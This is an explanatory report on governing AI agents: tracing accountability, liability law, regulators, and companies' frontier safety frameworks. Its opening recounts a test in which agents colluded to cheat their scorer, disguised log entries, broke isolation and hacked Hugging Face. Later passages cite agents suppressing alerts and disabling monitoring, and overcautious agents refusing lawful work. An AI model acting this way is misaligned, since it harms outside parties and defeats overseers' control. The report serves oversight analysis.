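In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of their hacking skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers.

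The attack began as an attempt to cheat. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, because of flaws in the test. They worked together to learn how the tasks were scored and how to cheat the scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours but believed the scorer would reject it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer.

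The agents also divided the work. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR believes that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the results alone. More than 90% of the agents already active in the group quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

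Isolation, one of several kinds of lever the incident tested, failed. OpenAI had not enabled communication between the agents, but they communicated through research infrastructure they shared, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. A deployer that wants to keep agents apart therefore has to check message channels and everything else the agents can all read or change.

Monitoring and incident response were too slow. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. More than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and the attack accelerated on 11 July. OpenAI now plans to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. With an alert that fast, someone with the authority to stop the test could have ended the collaboration more than two days before the attack.

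The incident also exposed a weakness in activity logs. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained actions that agents had disguised, apparently as small experiments. Investigators need a copy of the log that agents cannot alter, made by software the agents do not control.

Outside investigation worked better, but it had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they found that those agents made mistakes. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to cover the causes, which could take weeks or months, and to report the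 basic facts sooner.

All the agents belonged to one organisation, so the incident did not test marketplace rules, shared standards or circuit breakers between companies. Controls should be easiest to apply within a single organisation, but the incident still harmed an outside company.

The incident also cannot show how often ordinary agents would behave this way. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend for production. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production safeguards would have detected the incident. METR did not test that claim, but thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

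Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond that one model. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, though with its usual filters in place. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. These were tests too, so they do not show how often purchasing agents or office assistants would behave this way.

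Impossible tasks are common at work. A manager at a manufacturer might ask for 500 bearings at a price that no supplier will accept. Before connecting its agents to one another, the manufacturer could give the group such an order in a sandbox and see whether the agents report that they cannot fill it or look for a way around the rules.

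## How can an agent's action be traced to someone who answers for it?

Suppose the manager asks the purchasing agent for 500 bearings for no more than $4,000 in total, and a truck delivers 5,000 to the manufacturer with an invoice for $37,000. The supplier has an order from the manufacturer's agent and wants to be paid. Somebody has to absorb the $33,300 cost of the 4,500 unwanted bearings.

Several parties contributed to the mistake. A developer trained the model, a service firm built the agent and runs it, and the manufacturer switched it on. Inside the service firm's software, the purchasing agent gave the job to a negotiating agent, which passed it to an ordering agent. The supplier sells bearings in boxes of ten, and the negotiating agent asked for 500 boxes. The ordering agent's payment tool could have blocked spending above $4,000, but nobody had passed the limit on to it.

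### Following the order back

To find out who should pay, the companies need several records, which different parties hold.

| What the companies need to know | Where they can find out | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Did an agent send the order, and which one? | The agent identifier attached to the order | Supplier |
| Who runs that agent, and for whom? | A register of agents, or details attached to the identifier | Registrar or service firm |
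| Where did 500 become 5,000? | Activity logs | Service firm; the supplier for messages it received |
| Did the ordering agent have authority to spend $37,000? | A record of delegated authority | Service firm and manufacturer |
| Who must pay? | Contracts and the law | The companies and, if they disagree, a court |

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, describe agent identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They concentrate on agents that one firm runs and offers to users, as the service firm does here. Such a firm can already see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can label, record and monitor the agent's work without new access. They do not ask governments to require these measures immediately, because researchers still know too little about whether the measures are feasible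 and how much they would reduce privacy.

### What an identifier proves

An identifier can be a short piece of text that the agent's software adds to each request. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. An identifier that shows only that an agent was involved would be enough for a law that requires bots to disclose themselves. But for the supplier to find the manufacturer, each running agent would need its own identifier.

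Chan and colleagues would also attach an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could describe the underlying model, including its test results and past incidents, and list the agent's tools, permissions and goal. It could also state whether a person or another agent started the agent, and name the user, the developer and the compute provider. A regulator who received complaints about a fraudulent agent could then find the firm running it and ask that firm to investigate the agent or shut it down.

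A dishonest operator could enter any name on a card, so the card is only as reliable as whoever checked it. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies certify identifiers, much as certificate authorities vouch for websites. They point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates free and automatically. But Let's Encrypt confirms only that an applicant controls a web address, without checking who the applicant is. An equivalent for agents could show that two requests came from the same operator, but a supplier trying to collect $37,000 needs a register that has verified the operator's legal name.

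If the identifier is cryptographically signed, the service firm's software signs each order with a secret key held by the firm. The supplier checks the signature against a public key in the register. A match proves that someone with the secret key signed the order and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not prove that only authorized people had access to the key, that the manager wanted 5,000 bearings, or that the agent had authority to buy them.

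The index by Staufer and colleagues found that only one of 30 prominent agents signed its web requests. Booth and three colleagues wrote NIST's October 2026 design tenets for a series on identity, authentication and authorisation. In the bearings dispute, identity is which agent placed the order, authentication is proof that it was that agent, and authorisation is what the agent was entitled to buy. The companies disagree only about authorisation, which a signature alone cannot settle. The tenets appeared as a blog post, so no company has to follow them.

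### Logs and real-time monitoring

The service firm's activity log would show that the negotiating agent received an instruction for 500 bearings and sent a request for 500 boxes. The supplier's log would confirm that the request arrived in that form. Having both logs is useful because each company has an interest in the outcome and might alter or lose its own.

The service firm's lineage record needs an entry for every hand-off, or the investigators will see only the manager's instruction and the final order. The record should also distinguish between recommending an action, deciding on it and executing it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does. A negotiating agent that only suggested buying 500 boxes would be in a different position from one that committed the manufacturer to buying them.

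Logs also have to be kept long enough for someone to discover the harm. If the service firm deletes them after 30 days and the manufacturer finds the surplus at a quarterly stock count, the evidence will be gone. Chan and colleagues point out that harm can appear long after an agent has stopped running, and that a new agent may continue an old one's work from the same memory. Investigators would then have to combine the two agents' logs.

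Real-time monitoring can prevent the loss rather than just explain it afterwards. The service firm's software could pause any order more than five times the usual size until the manager confirms it, as banks suspend a card when they suspect fraud. Monitoring does not require storing anything, so a customer worried about trade secrets might accept it but refuse logging. However, it only catches problems that software can recognise immediately, such as a broken spending limit, so a slow drift towards one supplier would show up only in the logs.

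A monitor can also combine information about several agents, for example to detect that many of them are raising prices together. But the agents must not be able to interfere with it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit described by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

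Tracing an agent's action to a responsible person is harder when people run agents on their own machines, because no service provider keeps records. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks, shops and other services refuse agents that lack a trusted identifier. An agent could get around this by using the ordinary website as a person would. The service could ask for proof of human identity before high-risk actions, but an agent might forge or steal the documents.

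### Delegated authority

The identifier and logs would show that the ordering agent spent $37,000. Whether it should have been able to depends on how the agents passed authority to one another. The usual rule is that an agent should hold no more power than the one that appointed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* divides an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The rule has to hold for each set:

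helper's authority ⊆ appointing agent's authority

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the helper's set is also in the appointing agent's set. For example, a helper that cannot read salary records must not be able to appoint another helper that can.

Copying a spending limit from agent to agent doesn't limit their total spending. If the purchasing agent may spend $4,000 and gives three helpers a limit of $4,000 each, no helper has a higher limit than the purchasing agent, but together they can spend $12,000. The helpers need either to divide the $4,000 among themselves or to share an account that tracks their combined spending.

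The service firm could apply the rule by giving each helper a credential that states the job, the remaining budget, the expiry date and which agent issued it. The payment tool would read the credential and refuse any payment outside those limits. Guidance from American and allied cyber agencies also recommends giving agents the least access they need and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. A credential for $4,000 would have stopped the bearings order without anyone having to work out what the negotiating agent had misunderstood.

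As an illustration, suppose a job passes through ten hand-offs, and at each one there is an independent 2% chance that an agent exceeds its authority. The chance that this happens at least once is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Now suppose software checks each hand-off and blocks some of the excesses.

| Share of excesses each check catches | Remaining chance per hand-off | Remaining chance over ten hand-offs |
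|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% |
| Half | 1% | 10% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

A single check at the end that caught 90% of the faulty chains would also leave a risk of about 2%. But by then an agent might already have read confidential files or promised something to a supplier. Checks along the way stop the job earlier and show where the problem arose, but they cause more interruptions. If each check blocks 1% of proper hand-offs, about 10% of jobs will stop needlessly at least once.

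Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are probably not independent. In the extreme case, either all ten hand-offs exceed their authority or none do. The chance of a failure somewhere in the chain is then only 2%, but each failure involves all ten hand-offs. A checker that used the same model might also miss it. Ordinary software that compares two lists of permissions avoids this problem, but it cannot detect a mistake within the agent's authority, such as spending $3,900 on bearings of the wrong size.

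### Who pays for the bearings?

Software cannot own money or be sued, so any claim has to reach a person or a company. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, reasoned similarly about the federal hacking law. It took the view that a person, not the agentic tool, does the "accessing", according to Masnick and Moody of the technology blog Techdirt. Deciding which person is responsible remains difficult.

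Agency law, the law on people who act for others, offers one way to decide. A human buyer's order binds a company if the company had agreed to such orders (actual authority) or had led the supplier to believe it had (apparent authority). An AI agent isn't a legal person, so these rules don't apply to it directly, but a court could ask similar questions about the manufacturer's conduct. The manager never agreed to spend $37,000, but if the manufacturer had paid for large orders from the same agent before, the supplier could argue that it reasonably relied on this one. That argument would be much weaker if the agent's card had stated a $4,000 limit. Publishing the limit therefore protects the manufacturer and gives the supplier a reason to read the card.

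In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt examines AI agents through agency law and the economics behind it. Kolt finds problems familiar from human agents: the principal knows less than the agent about the work, has to leave it some discretion, and cannot be sure of its loyalty. Principals usually respond with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may work poorly on software that acts very fast, at great scale and for reasons that are hard to interpret. For example, a bonus that motivates a human buyer to bargain well would not motivate a program.

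Disloyalty may be the hardest of these problems for the manufacturer to detect. If the service firm earned a commission on every bearing sold, it might build an agent that favoured large orders, and the manufacturer could mistake a 500-box order for an honest error. Kolt proposes new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and hold someone liable for them. The analysis is more useful for identifying where rules for human agents fail than for deciding how a developer, a service firm and a customer should share a loss.

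Contract law is clearer about the supplier. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The manufacturer therefore can't escape the order merely because nobody read it. It might have a defence if the supplier knew, or should have known, that an order ten times the usual size was a mistake. If the supplier's own agent accepted the order within a second, a court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts as the supplier's.

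The manufacturer could then try to recover its money from the service firm, but their contract may limit what it can claim. If the service costs $200 a month and the contract caps claims at a year's fees, the manufacturer would recover at most $2,400 of its $33,300 loss. It probably has no contract with the model's developer.

Negligence does not require a contract. The manufacturer would have to show that another company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Each company could blame the others:

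- The manufacturer had not set a hard limit on the account.
- The service firm's software had dropped the manager's limit at a hand-off.
- The developer's model had confused boxes with bearings.

Courts have had few chances to decide what reasonable care means for an agent, though guidance such as the cyber agencies have published may help them. Many legal systems also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. But a company cannot simply blame its software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

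Product liability applies even if nobody can prove that the producer was careless. In many places, it is unclear whether an online service counts as a product, and which company produced the defect when one supplied the model and another the tools. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles part of this by treating software as a product, but only if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive compensates individuals, not companies, so the manufacturer could not use it. It would be more useful to someone whose family photographs an agent had destroyed.

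The model's developer is the hardest party to reach by these routes because it is furthest from the dispute. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. One practical answer is to make the deployer pay first and let it claim against its suppliers. An outsider could then get its money without having to understand the whole chain, but a small deployer could end up paying for a fault it had no means of finding.

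Chan and colleagues suggest more lenient treatment for people who run their own agents if they have adopted identifiers and logs, much as American regulators can reduce fines for organisations that follow certain health-privacy standards. This would reward good record-keeping, but if it also reduced compensation, victims would bear more of their losses themselves.

### Agents that obey the law

A different proposal is for agents to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argue that agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and that the law should place duties directly on agents. A corrupt official could then not simply replace reluctant staff with software that obeys every order.

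O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can read laws as written and reason about them. This answers critics of building law into software, who have long objected that legal rules need interpretation and cannot be translated into code. Lawyers would still disagree about what a law means, however. An overcautious agent might refuse lawful work, and one that served an oppressive government might enforce unjust laws without the hesitation that human officials sometimes show. The proposal focuses on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which reduces the risk of overcaution more than the risk of enforcing unjust laws.

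Another obstacle is that agents may not obey the law reliably. In the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, most models usually broke the rule on urgent orders despite an instruction to obey all laws. Training might work better than an instruction, but the experiment did not test models trained to obey the law. In any case, a duty on the agent cannot compensate anyone, because the agent has no assets. Nor would it have prevented the bearings order, since buying too many bearings is legal.

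### Regulators in Britain

British regulators have begun by applying existing law. On 30 October 2026, the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which regulate competition, financial services, data protection and communications, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). This joint statement explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) summarises its message as being that the law still applies, especially to companies that offer agents to consumers. Under this approach, a deployer remains just as responsible when its agent acts autonomously.

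The Information Commission, the data protection regulator, had already taken that position. On 8 October it announced enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents, some of which had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

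These enquiries have so far led to no penalties or findings of breach, as Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents*. The regulator has also opened a six-week call for evidence to help it write guidance and a statutory code, which suggests that it does not expect existing law to resolve every case. Neely, who advises companies, nevertheless recommends that they name an accountable owner for every agent now. In the bearings case, naming an owner would at least have made clear whose job it was to set the spending limit.

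In financial services, companies may have to accept responsibility before they launch an agent. Technology firms whose agents arrange loans, make payments or invest for consumers could come under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A firm that needs authorisation must first identify itself to the regulator, so nobody has to trace it after a loss.

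The four regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November about their joint work and what they expect of firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open", and criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. An agent that fills in a benefit claim wrongly raises the same problem as the bearings order, but the consequences are more serious for someone who depends on the money.

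### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had developed the models, run the agents and designed the test, so tracing the attack to the company was not the main difficulty. The state still has to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Neither claim requires the court to treat an agent as a legal actor. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that talk of "rogue" AI obscures how the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

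The state makes its allegations on information and belief, meaning that it believes them to be true but has yet to prove them. The main points have different standing:

| Point | Standing |
|---|---|
| Experimental models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI acknowledged this in August |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state alleges that OpenAI admitted this to its investigators, having publicly disclosed 27 incidents |
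| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | Allegation; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI broke the law | No court had ruled on this when the state filed its suit |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published. If other laboratories had the same problem, that might support OpenAI's claim that the problem is hard to solve, but it would also make the attack easier to foresee.

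California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The penalty could be far larger if the court instead counted the people misled. The orders could still matter more than the penalties, because they could require better monitoring before the next test.

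### Privacy and anonymity

The records that would settle the bearings dispute could also expose the manufacturer's business secrets, and a personal agent's logs might contain medical questions or private messages. Chan and colleagues warn that if people hand over many of their activities to agents, information about the agents is also information about the people. Governments or companies could then monitor people through a few large providers more easily than they could directly.

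An earlier paper from the DRCF, a group of British regulators, advised companies to have agents produce auditable records and to restrict agents to the data they need, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The two aims are compatible if the log records which file an agent opened and what it did next, without copying the whole file. A less detailed log is safer to keep but may omit the information that shows where an error occurred.

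Access to records can vary in detail and in quantity. A researcher might need only totals, while an investigator looking into one order might need the names behind that order alone. Chan and colleagues would release identifiable records if the investigator shows a compelling need, an independent adjudicator approves, or both. They cite the US commodity trading regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a set threshold. A register of agents could similarly collect little information on an agent that compares prices and much more on one that moves large sums.

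An agent's identifier need not reveal a name to everyone who sees it. The supplier needs to know that a verified business is responsible for the order and how much the agent may spend. The registrar could keep the manufacturer's name and release it if a dispute arose. An identifier that never changed would let sellers track the agent from shop to shop, even if it contained no name. Using a new identifier for each purchase would prevent this, but would also stop honest agents from building a reputation. Because the registrar would hold the names, it would become an attractive target for thieves and for governments trying to identify their critics.

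Universal identification could also strengthen the largest companies. If useful services accepted only agents from a few certified firms, users would have to accept those firms' terms, including excessive logging. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source tools for creating identifiers, and would prioritize identifying agents in business uses and high-risk services over personal ones. That seems sensible, since a supplier that ships $37,000 of goods on credit has good reason to check who will pay, while a website offering free information about an illness seldom needs to know whose agent is reading it.

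## What do AI companies commit to for their own agents?

In December 2023, when few AI agent products existed, OpenAI published an early list of safeguards for them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested seven practices for companies: checking that an agent suits its task, requiring approval for risky actions, choosing cautious defaults, showing users what the agent is doing, having a second AI system monitor it, making its actions traceable to someone, and keeping it possible to switch off. None of these was binding, even on OpenAI. Approval requests, activity displays and stop buttons have since become common, but traceability has not, as the rarity of signed web requests shows.

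The leading developers make firmer commitments in their frontier safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. These frameworks deal with catastrophes, so they cover an agent that helps to build its own successor but not a purchasing agent that orders too many bearings.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect in July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. All three cover AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner.

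| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | High: as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost, or has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
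| Test | Judgement, based on capability tests and internal data | Capability tests, then expert judgement | Early-warning tests, then an overall assessment |
| Safeguard | Logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, security research, public risk reports | High: stronger security. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Stronger security; a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable |
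| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

The table gives Google DeepMind's thresholds as worded in September 2025. In version 3.1, the company merged this area with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and added lower "tracked" levels that give earlier warning. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the lower levels but calls the new governance section thin.

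*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI has not specified which safeguards would be enough at the framework's Critical level. Until it does, the framework calls for a halt to further development. The rule is strict on paper, but it gives OpenAI a reason to avoid concluding that a model is Critical.

None of these thresholds is based directly on inference compute or the number of agents, but Anthropic's cost condition depends partly on the price of inference. Suppose agents could already replace its researchers, but at 50 times the cost. If the price of running them fell 13-fold in a year, as prices have on some benchmarks, they would cost just under four times as much as the staff, and an unchanged model would meet the threshold.

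Groups of agents get less attention. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis of any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but does not limit how many agents may work together or what they may share. The 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate during OpenAI's July test would not have crossed a threshold by doing so.

### What it takes to double the pace

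Anthropic defines "double the rate of progress" as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, developers normally use three times as much training compute each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

If compute still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the other factor of 27. Since 27 = 3³, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as usual. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments, so if the two matter equally, tripling the speed with the same compute takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

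Cotra estimates that the requirement was initially four to nine times the labour and is perhaps ten times today, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve. If it is roughly right, AI will have multiplied the work of Anthropic's researchers several times over before the company reaches its threshold. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the threshold refers to overall progress, not researchers' productivity. A threshold based on productivity would give earlier warning.

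### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on subjective assessments. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, and that METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

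METR then spent 11 weeks studying the question with unusual access to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of the evidence its staff found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the findings:

- Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.
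- AI tentatively accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.
- The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, it decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz objects to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

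A range of 1.1 to 2.9 does not show whether the true figure is above or below 2, but the policy can apply without proof of a doubling. Anthropic need only observe or expect one, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. The case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold as worded is therefore stronger than the case that it has not, although the benchmarks provide little evidence about messier research.

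The other half of the threshold, full replacement of research staff, is further from being met. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". That goal is separate from OpenAI's framework and meeting it triggers no safeguard, although it sounds close to the framework's High threshold. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's critical levels, though Gemini 4 has since replaced that model.

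### Thresholds for autonomy

The companies have moved away from treating autonomy alone as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described required its stricter safeguards. OpenAI added self-replication and resistance to shutdown to its framework in 2025, but only as "research" categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI studies these abilities but has not set a level at which safeguards become compulsory.

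Anthropic's current policy instead covers "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and deception to plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold depends on access as well as capability and autonomy, so Anthropic could bring a system below it by restricting the system's access, without changing the model.

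Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on several separate claims rather than a single test. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report also lists safeguards such as a review before staff start using a model, automated monitoring of internal use, sandboxes and code review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

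Google DeepMind's approach concerns instrumental reasoning, which here means a model's ability to work out how to get around human control. Google DeepMind describes its automated monitoring for this as exploratory, according to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies.

None of the three companies sets a threshold based on how often a person must approve an agent's actions. Under their frameworks, the companies mainly assess the model, not the settings of the agent built on it.

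### How much research do agents already do?

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and these ratings may overstate the models' contribution.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead.

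In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

Suppose OpenAI's staff hand over 100 tasks of three hours each, spend half an hour checking every result, and redo the failures themselves.

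| Success rate | Hours spent checking | Hours spent redoing failures | Saving compared with 300 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 225 | 8% |
| 46% | 50 | 162 | 29% |
| 79% | 50 | 63 | 62% |

The saving grows faster than the success rate because the time spent checking stays the same. The saving would shrink if staff needed longer to find subtle errors. The two companies' figures cannot be compared, since one is a share of all work and the other is a success rate on chosen tasks. Neither company uses its figure as the test in its framework.

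### Why use before release matters

A rule that takes effect when a developer releases a model to the public does not cover the developer's internal use of the model before then. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Internal use can be riskier than a customer's use because an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the code that trains the next model, or the results that people rely on to judge whether it is safe.

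Outsiders may not be able to judge how a company uses a model internally from the public product. Willison (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited how much the model would help customers build frontier language models. An evaluator who tested only the restricted version would have underestimated what the model could do for research.

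AI companies' safety frameworks have begun to cover internal models. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews for advanced research capabilities to large-scale internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, although a High rating in cybersecurity probably also triggers safeguards for large-scale internal use, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

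Even so, reporting is slow compared with the research. METR's doubts about Anthropic's mid-July models appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the usual pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months of ordinary progress in that time. Anthropic's 30-day period also starts only when the company itself concludes that the risk has risen.

### What developers disclose about their products

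The frameworks cover a few developers' most capable models. The best source on disclosure about agents that people can buy is the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of public information on each of 30 agents, which they chose for their independence, public impact and availability. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, mostly those about safety and how agents interact with other systems.

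| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 | 13% |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 | 17% |
| Testing by a third party | 7 | 23% |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | 67% |

The researchers assigned autonomy levels themselves, using Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. Chat agents were at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where the user can do little once a task has begun. Business agents were at levels 1 and 2 while a company set them up, but at levels 3 to 5 once they were running. Of the 13 agents at the two highest levels, only four came with published safety tests of the agent itself.

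Like the index's other figures, these measure what companies disclose, not how safe their agents are. Documents the researchers missed probably explain few of the gaps. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and developers sent substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

Low disclosure matters most to companies that buy agents the seller built on another developer's model, because that developer's published tests do not cover the tools, memory and permissions the seller added. The manufacturer that bought the purchasing agent would have to test these itself or trust the seller.

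### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can change their own rules much faster than a legislature can change a law. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and one of them gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for research, while the longer wait in Amodei's proposed legislation has not been enacted. When OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a new model, it told the public the next day.

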